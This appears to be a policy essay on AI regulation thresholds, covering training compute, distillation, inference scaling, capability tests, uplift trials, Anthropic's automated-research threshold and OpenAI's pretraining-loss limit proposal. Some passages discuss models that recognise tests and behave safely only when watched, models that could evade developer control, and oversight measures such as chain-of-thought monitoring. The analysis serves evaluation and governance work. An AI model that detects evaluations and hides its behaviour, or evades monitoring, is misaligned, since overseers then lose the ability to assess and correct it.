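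In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and policy writers from Google DeepMind examined how this affects thresholds. Their main example compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which they believed to be GPT-4o with reasoning training added. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science and from 50 to 95 percent on hard competition mathematics. They estimated that the added training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and they thought performance would hardly have changed if OpenAI had spent that compute on more pretraining. Part of o1's gain came from longer thinking when answering, not from the added training alone.

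A developer might pretrain a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and use another 10 percent for reasoning training, for a total of 5.5 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The finished model could then match one trained only by pretraining with 2.5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Its total would still be well below the American threshold, because the law adds the two kinds of training together as if an operation in each contributed equally to capability.

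Compute spent on reasoning training was also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, it had been rising tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Starting from 10 percent and growing tenfold every four months, reasoning training would catch up with pretraining in about five months. That pace could not last long afterwards, because reasoning training would already be using a large part of the company's chips. As its share grows, total compute reflects reasoning training better. But nobody knows how much of one kind of compute produces the same gain in capability as a given amount of the other, or whether that ratio stays constant as both grow.

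Capability growth sped up at about the right time for reasoning training to be responsible. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The timing alone proves little, since developers were changing much else. Anthropic's own records are more specific. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's version of the index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese AI news site's account of Kaplan's article. The improvement therefore came after pretraining, the stage that scaling laws describe.

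### Computation when the model runs

A user can also get better results from a finished model, without adding to its training compute, by letting it compute for longer. The model can reason at greater length, try a problem many times, or work with tools such as a code editor.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of writing a working software exploit each time it tries. If it makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. A model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 8 × 10^17 operations, or about 43 minutes on one A100 chip at full speed. Repeated attempts are useful only if the user can recognise success. It is easy to tell whether an exploit works, but someone who asks for 100 designs for a new toxin still has to find out which, if any, work.

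*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling could make training thresholds ineffective, because people could use more compute at inference to make a model trained below the threshold match those above it. Ansari gives a hypothetical capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers once, but only 10^24 if it can sample and reason at length. In *Beyond Training* (2026), he finds that the thresholds in the EU's law and President Biden's order do not address inference compute, though he still thinks they are useful for initial screening.

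The gains from using more computation per problem are limited. In one test, performance kept improving as computation per problem rose 10,000-fold, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* notes that models usually reach a plateau, and that getting past it takes researchers a lot of work. A model at the level of GPT-4 might get little benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase. Users of larger models can also use more computation, so larger models may keep their lead if everyone does. The problem for a regulator is a small model whose user is willing to pay for the extra computation.

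Adding the compute a model uses while answering to the legal total would be awkward, because a developer knows how much compute it used for training but not how long future users will let the model work on a problem. The same model might be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Capability tests can account for this variation better, provided that testers give the model generous time and good tools.

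### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the compute. Meta also distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

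The total compute behind a student model includes its own training, the teacher's training and the thinking the teacher does to produce examples. Epoch AI found that rules typically count only the first. A company might train a teacher with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then a student with 2 × 10^25. The student would be far below the American threshold even if it could do nearly everything the teacher could. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes for another to learn from, but Biden's order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4, which learned partly from text written by GPT-4o, generating this data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

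How much distillation weakens a compute threshold as a filter depends on who owns the teacher model. If the same company built the teacher and the student, a regulator who examines the teacher already knows roughly what the student can do, and can ask the company about the student. If the student learned from a rival's model, its developer may never have trained anything large enough to draw the regulator's attention. Published rates of algorithmic progress can leave out the effect of distillation entirely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded distilled models from the data for its estimates to isolate the effect of a model's final training run.

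### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. He said these included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and that outsiders tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and warned that progress could accelerate without larger training runs as AI takes over more of the research. He wants regulators to lower the compute threshold and also consider capabilities and the speed of research.

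Kaplan went further in an article published the same day. According to 机器之心, he thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. He also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The total compute a company owns may therefore still predict how capable its models are, even if the size of one training run does not.

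The disclosure is the best evidence so far that frontier models can fall below the American threshold, since it comes from someone with access to the numbers. But McCandlish did not say which models he meant or give a total for any of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figures include training after pretraining. That rules out one way the claim could have misled, but it is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used for synthetic data, or for a teacher model if it used one.

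"Most" also leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, points out that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, California's threshold would cover the models that worry people most, and Anthropic would count as a frontier developer whatever its other models used. Nesov also considers a case in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and new methods have since tripled efficiency. A developer would then need 10^26 FLOP to match it, which is almost exactly California's threshold. These are guesses, and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing each model's training compute and explaining how it counted.

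### A misplaced line or a broken ranking

This evidence shows that 10^26 FLOP no longer indicates the same level of capability as it did in 2023. That could be because the threshold is at the wrong level, or because compute no longer ranks models by capability. A legislature can fix only the first problem by changing the number.

To see the difference, suppose that what matters for capability is effective compute, e × C, where C is training compute and e is how much a developer gets out of each operation. If better methods triple e for everyone, the order of the models stays the same, and a threshold one third as high will cover the same ones as before. Epoch AI says as much in a footnote: if better pretraining algorithms were the only change, policymakers could respond by updating the threshold from time to time. But if e differs between developers, a model with less compute can come out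 ahead. Model B overtakes model A when

e_B / e_A > C_A / C_B.

A model with a tenth of the compute therefore needs more than ten times the efficiency.

Such reversals have happened at the frontier. On CSIS's count, GPT-4.5 was one of the three models above 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was not, though they were released within two months of each other. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. OpenAI's next major model also used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to the title of an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, although the same title predicts that GPT-6 "probably won't". McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges that he cannot see their figures. If he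 is right, some Claude models below the threshold are probably more capable than rival models above it.

These examples all compare models with fairly similar compute. Suppose, for illustration, that compute across the whole industry has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and that e varies independently with a standard deviation of about a factor of three. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. If both quantities follow a bell curve on that scale, the correlation between compute and effective compute is 1 / √(1 + 0.25), or 0.89. In a random pair of models, the one with more compute would then be the more capable one 85 percent of the time.

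Among frontier models whose compute varies only by a factor of two, the correlation falls to about 0.51, and the larger model is the more capable one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The technology is the same in both calculations, but these models are closer in compute, so differences in efficiency matter more.

Compute is still good at separating frontier models from small ones, since a model trained with a thousandth of the compute would need to be a thousand times more efficient to catch up, but it is bad at ranking the leading models. The American threshold falls among those leading models, where its errors are most frequent and a modest gain in efficiency can move a model from one side to the other. A threshold well below the frontier would miss fewer of the most capable models but cover more harmless ones. Epoch AI similarly expects frontier capabilities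 to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute.

Distillation could make compute a worse predictor of capability than this calculation suggests, because it gives the highest efficiency to some of the smallest models. Then e depends on C, and ranking models by compute could become unreliable across the whole range. Methods that work only at scale have the opposite effect, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

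A regulator could test whether training compute still predicts capability with data that developers already have. It would compare models released in the same six months and check whether those trained with more compute score higher on the same tests. If they do, but every model scores higher than models with the same compute did a year earlier, the threshold should move. If they don't, the regulator needs a different proxy. If the comparison mixed old and new models, algorithmic progress would look like a failure of compute to predict scores. Hardly anyone outside the companies can make this comparison at present, because most developers keep their training compute secret from competitors.

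## How well measured capability predicts harm

A capability threshold avoids the weaknesses of training compute as a proxy because it is based on tests of the finished model. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it doesn't matter whether that ability came from a large training run, a better method or a rival's model. But the threshold works only if the tests show what the model can do and that ability predicts harm reasonably well.

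### How a company threshold works

Koessler and colleagues recount that sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The leading developers' frameworks follow similar steps. A company names a capability it fears and designs tests for it. Staff use the results to judge whether a new model has the capability. If it does, the company must apply particular safeguards before releasing the model.

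Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports the company's tests before release. Anthropic judged, with "some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

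OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) contain comparable thresholds.

| Company and threshold | What the model could do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | Biological safeguards on the public version, vetting for the other |
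| OpenAI, "High" in biology and chemistry | Give such a person meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, before release |
| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift 1" | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed argument that the risk is acceptable, before release |

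The first two definitions describe almost the same event. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 stops the threshold from rising as other companies' chatbots improve. Without a fixed baseline, each new model might add only a little to what people could already get elsewhere, and none would ever cross the threshold. Google DeepMind's definition includes the expected harm, so its staff need some view of who the attackers are and what they could do before they can apply it. That makes it partly a risk threshold, with the same advantages and need for guesswork.

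None of the three definitions contains a number. Levy and Perl (2026) found in *Bounding the Black Box* that the EU AI Act and the other major regulatory frameworks they examined do not quantify acceptable risk either. They propose that, as in aviation, a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and testers estimate whether a system meets it. However, their statistical tools measure a system's own errors and not deliberate attacks, which are the main concern in the thresholds above.

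### From capability to harm

Fable and Mythos would get the same score on any test of underlying capability, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the latest versions, too, are a single model. But they don't carry the same risk, because different people can use them and they refuse different things. For misuse, one can write the steps between capability and harm as

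added attacks per year = N × u × (1 − s) × (1 − d).

Here N is the number of people who try to use the model for an attack, u is how much the model's help raises each person's chance of success, s is the share of these people the safeguards stop, and d is the share of otherwise successful attacks that society's defences stop. Only u reflects the model's capability, and it also depends on how skilled the attacker already is.

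In a hypothetical case, there are 20 would-be attackers, a model raises each one's chance of mounting an attack in a given year by 2 percentage points, and defences stop half of the attacks. Without safeguards, the model adds 20 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. With safeguards that stop 95 percent of the attackers from getting its help, it adds 0.01 a year, or one a century. A weaker model that raises the chance by only half a point, released without safeguards, adds 0.05 a year, five times as many as the stronger model with safeguards.

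A capability threshold is used only to decide when a model needs safeguards, so the relevant risk is the risk without them. In the example, the stronger model is riskier when neither model has safeguards, so this doesn't rule out capability as a proxy for that decision.

Koessler and colleagues suggest working backwards from an acceptable level of risk to the capability at which a model would exceed it. If society will tolerate one added attack a century, the unprotected model reaches that limit when u is 0.1 percentage points, so the company should require safeguards from there. Safeguards that stop 95 percent of attackers are enough until u reaches 2 points, so a second threshold belongs there. If the number of attackers doubles, both thresholds should fall by half, even though the model hasn't changed. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company which must keep its estimated risk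 below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. A capability threshold doesn't remove that incentive, since somebody still has to choose N and d, but they choose them before the company has a particular model it wants to sell.

When a model acts on its own, its tendencies matter, rather than the intent of a person misusing it, and a model that could evade its developers' control may never do so. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain how its models behave, not because of any new capability threshold.

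The developer's conduct matters too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and management, so even a rigorous test of one model is not enough. A thief might steal a model that its developer never released, or the developer might use it carelessly inside the company. The paper calls for outside auditors to examine the whole organisation, with access to confidential information, and to state how long their findings remain valid, since a conclusion can become misleading within days of a change to the system.

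### Trials with real users

The term u is the one in the formula that researchers can measure directly. They do this through uplift studies, trials that give some people a model and compare them with people who have none. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Active Site, a nonprofit, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

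By then OpenAI's o3 had already outscored most expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The trial is good evidence that regulators cannot infer a large effect from such scores alone, at least for novices and the models of mid-2025. People can misunderstand correct advice, ask the wrong question or lack the manual skill to carry out the answer.

The study is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about nine percentage points to a rise of about six. That range includes the 2-point rise in the invented example, which would add an attack every five years. The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, although chance could explain the difference.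 Across all the tasks, using a language model multiplied the rate of success by an estimated 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The study also does not cover skilled attackers, who may know what to ask, or models released since. Uplift studies take months and newer models appear in the meantime, so a company that waited for one before every release would usually be studying the previous model. Companies rely mostly on faster tests and occasionally run an uplift study to check what those tests' scores mean.

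### How many clean tests are enough

A finding that a model has a dangerous capability is fairly secure, because testers can repeat it. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to one request in ten, 100 attempts without one are very reassuring. But a model that would do so once in 10,000 requests would still pass the same test about 99 percent of the time.

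Kaur works out how many clean trials a tester needs. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the model gives harmful answers at some rate p or at half that rate. Each clean trial is slightly less likely under the first, so n clean trials multiply the odds in its favor by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

If the starting odds are even and an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay (a loss ratio of 100), the evidence must divide the odds by 100. Solving for n gives the second column below. The third column shows how often a model with the given rate would give no harmful answers on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set.

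| Rate of harmful answers, p | Clean trials needed | Chance of passing 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 94.9% |

Ruling out a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items, so developers can use existing tests to rule out common failures but not rare ones. A model that harmfully answers one in 10,000 dangerous requests would still give 100 harmful answers if people sent it a million such requests a year.

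The numbers in the table depend on the assumptions. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never gives a harmful answer would take about half as many trials, while a regulator who began more suspicious would need more. Kaur also assumes that the trials are independent, which they seldom are, because test writers produce many prompts by rewording a few. If prompts come in families of 25 and answers within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 915 prompts provide about as much information as 269 independent ones.

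Using better testers helps more than using longer lists of prompts. Suppose a team of experts can get a harmful answer out of 90 percent of unsafe models and only 10 percent of acceptable ones. Each time a separate team tries and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, so three failures cut them by a factor of 729 and easily meet the standard. A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the last answer.

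The 90 and 10 percent figures are invented, and a company would have to measure the real ones. Kaur explains that testers can measure the first figure by trying their methods on a reference model they know to be dangerous. Developers often build such models, but almost none publish how their tests performed on them. Without that result, an outsider can't tell whether testers found no danger because the model is safe or because the test is weak.

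### Weak elicitation and models that recognise tests

Elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, can take careful prompting, good tools, extra training or a lot of computation. Testers with a few days usually elicit less than determined users will over the following year, so a test score is closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what the model can do. Scores that depend on refusals are also unstable. Levy and Perl cite work in which trivial changes of wording switched leading models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

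Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5 in June 2026 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. Its evaluators still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. They reached this conclusion by judging how the model failed, with the score as one input.

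Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Suppose an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to one request in 100, but detects half of the tests and answers those safely. It would then give a harmful answer in one test in 200, the same rate as the better model in Kaur's comparison, so no number of clean trials could distinguish the two. Or suppose there is an even chance that an unsafe model would detect every test. A tester who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe could then never lower that probability below one in three, however many tests come back clean.

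To solve this problem, testers need tests that resemble ordinary use, or another kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, rather than more prompts of the same kind. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its safety argument that the company's models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise evaluations more often, than the company believes.

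### Anthropic's AI research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, one of its most important. The concern is that if AI takes over AI research, dangerous capabilities may arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Faster research could also bring better defences, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet the AI research and development threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress in one year that would have taken two years without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of this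 doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

Anthropic had struggled to measure this for most of the year. Its February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff about how useful they found its models. When METR (2026) reviewed that report in May, it found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how badly people judge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19 percent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 percent faster. (The tools were those of early 2025, and have improved a great deal since.)

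According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August report that it had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. On another measure, of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). METR, however, had found Mythos 5 generally better than an early version of Mythos Preview, so the ranking of the two depended on the test.

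The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July might plausibly have crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so crossing this threshold is at most a warning about later harm.

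METR's researchers also carried out a broader investigation, spending about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of progress at about twice its earlier rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that the researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

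That puts the central estimate exactly on the threshold, with a margin of error much wider than the gap in dispute. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on how one reads the policy. It requires only that AI explain a substantial part of a doubling in the pace of progress, and 80 percent surely qualifies. On this basis, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation. If the policy instead required AI to double progress by itself, the threshold would not be met if 80 percent is a share of the growth on a logarithmic scale, because AI alone would then have multiplied the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. METR's estimate also calls for caution because it concerns well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than it is overall.

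Cotra also shows why a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and she assumes a factor of two to three. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

speed-up in finding methods = √(speed-up in labour),

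so labour must have become four to nine times as productive. She thinks ten times is more likely, because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times, which agrees well, but it is the kind of self-report that METR's trial gave reason to doubt.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it described the threshold in its Securities and Exchange Commission filings. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the passage Zinner quotes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which followed on 10 November, the company said it had "met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall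 rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

A day earlier, Anthropic had released its newest model, Mythos 5.2. In the system card, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card includes a summary by METR (2026), which thought the model was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. METR wrote the summary on 23 September, before finishing its larger investigation, and Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accused Anthropic of misleading readers about the threshold.

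The two documents are logically consistent. A system card covers one model, and by METR's and Anthropic's accounts Mythos 5.2 could not replace the company's researchers. Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on a series of models and the company that builds them, so no test of a single model can establish it. But someone who read only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's view of its own progress.

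### Thresholds triggered by forecasts

One good reason to let a forecast trigger a threshold is that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is over, and safeguards then take more time to build. If measurement lags by three months and building the safeguards takes another six, a company that waits for proof is unprotected for nine months. Suppose each of those months adds 2 units of expected harm, and building unnecessary safeguards wastes the equivalent of 6. Acting on a forecast then saves 18 units when the forecast is right and loses 6 when it is wrong, so the company should act whenever the forecast has more than a 25 percent chance of being right.

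The low figure depends on a false alarm causing little disruption, and Anthropic's planned response roughly meets that condition. As Zinner describes it, the company intends to record all critical AI development work and have AI check the records for suspicious behaviour by people and models, invest in ambitious security research, and test its models' alignment more systematically. Anthropic separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its research. If it did, a false alarm would be far more disruptive, and the forecast would need to be much more reliable.

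A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. METR could examine the acceleration already visible in Anthropic's data, and it also saw the company's forecasts for future models. The public saw neither in full. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The filing omits which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the decision.

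At that point the threshold works less like a fixed rule and more like what Kaplow calls a standard, with Anthropic judging whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported itself in this case, which is to its credit, but the same discretion would have let it wait. The policy's wording does little to limit that discretion, since Anthropic wrote it and revised this threshold between its February and August reports.

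Regulators could keep the early warning and recover some of the certainty by requiring companies to make testable forecasts. For example, a developer would forecast a 70 percent chance that its pace of progress, measured on a named index, will exceed twice the baseline by June, and would give the full evidence to an auditor. If the predicted acceleration repeatedly failed to occur, or occurred much earlier than predicted, the regulator would know how much weight to give the next forecast.

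## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, an intermediate measure between compute and capability. A developer can track this loss during the first stage of training.

### How to calculate it

To measure a model's loss, a tester gives it text that it did not see in training and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate", in which the model receives the first three words and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate".

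Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in three places. The negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the loss, is 1.07. A better model that assigns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.74. About 70 percent of the improvement comes from the hardest token, although the better model still gives it a probability of only 0.2.

Unlike a FLOP count, pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, gave this as a reason to prefer loss to compute for slowing AI development. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

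Loss is still an imperfect measure of capability. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and even as a measure of prediction it depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.4 in two places and no other token more than 0.3. Its best guess is right both times, and its loss is 0.92. A second model gives the right token 0.9 in one place, but in the other it gives the right token 0.3 and a wrong token 0.6. Its best guess is right only half the time, but its loss is lower, at 0.65. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

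### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program can store a token in fewer bits if the model gave it a higher probability. At a loss of 0.9 nats, each token takes about 1.3 bits, and at 0.7 it takes about 1.0. Pachocki thinks new and surprising capabilities appear mainly when models get better at prediction.

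*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects models to recognise tests more often and current methods of auditing their alignment to work less well.

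He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and how to challenge the arguments that they are safe, before anyone uses them. He also proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow.

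*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Loss is hard to compare between companies, has no direct connection to evaluations anyone can act on, does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and has an unknown floor. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.65, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 40 percent of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only 5 percent.

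### The bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old rate, loss would take nine years to fall from GPT-4o's level of about 0.90 to the top of Pachocki's range. At the new rate, it would take about 15 months to reach the range and less than seven weeks to cross it. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR estimates a four- to tenfold acceleration, depending on how one fits the trend.

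The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and the published figures may not correct for that. This change could not have caused a bend in 2026, but if the new tokens were longer and so harder to predict, it could have hidden some earlier progress and made the later fall look more dramatic.

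Another worry is that OpenAI tested its models on code, which recent models see more of in training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and a mixture of other material for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The choice of text made little difference to his results. This weakens the worry, although he could not test OpenAI's models.

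Even if the bend is real, progress may not have permanently accelerated. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model that arrived around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spreading the fall since February over those two years as well gives an average of about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the old rate but well under half the new one.

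Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then, while OpenAI's was almost flat. The companies used different data, so the levels of their loss curves aren't comparable.

A more serious problem is that capability did not follow the same curve as loss. METR found no matching break in 2026 in either Epoch AI's capability index or its own. Epoch AI's index had already begun rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. Three METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. If they are right, this would explain why a limit on loss could have missed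 two years of rapid progress.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and welcomed Pachocki's disclosure. He shares the aim of preventing AI from improving itself without human oversight, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One drawback of a limit on pretraining loss is that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The last column shows what a hypothetical limit at 0.89 would have done.

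| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Limit at 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A lower bound is useful for deciding which models to examine, since a model with very low loss is probably very capable. But a ceiling is meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of the models it allows, and that requires an upper bound.

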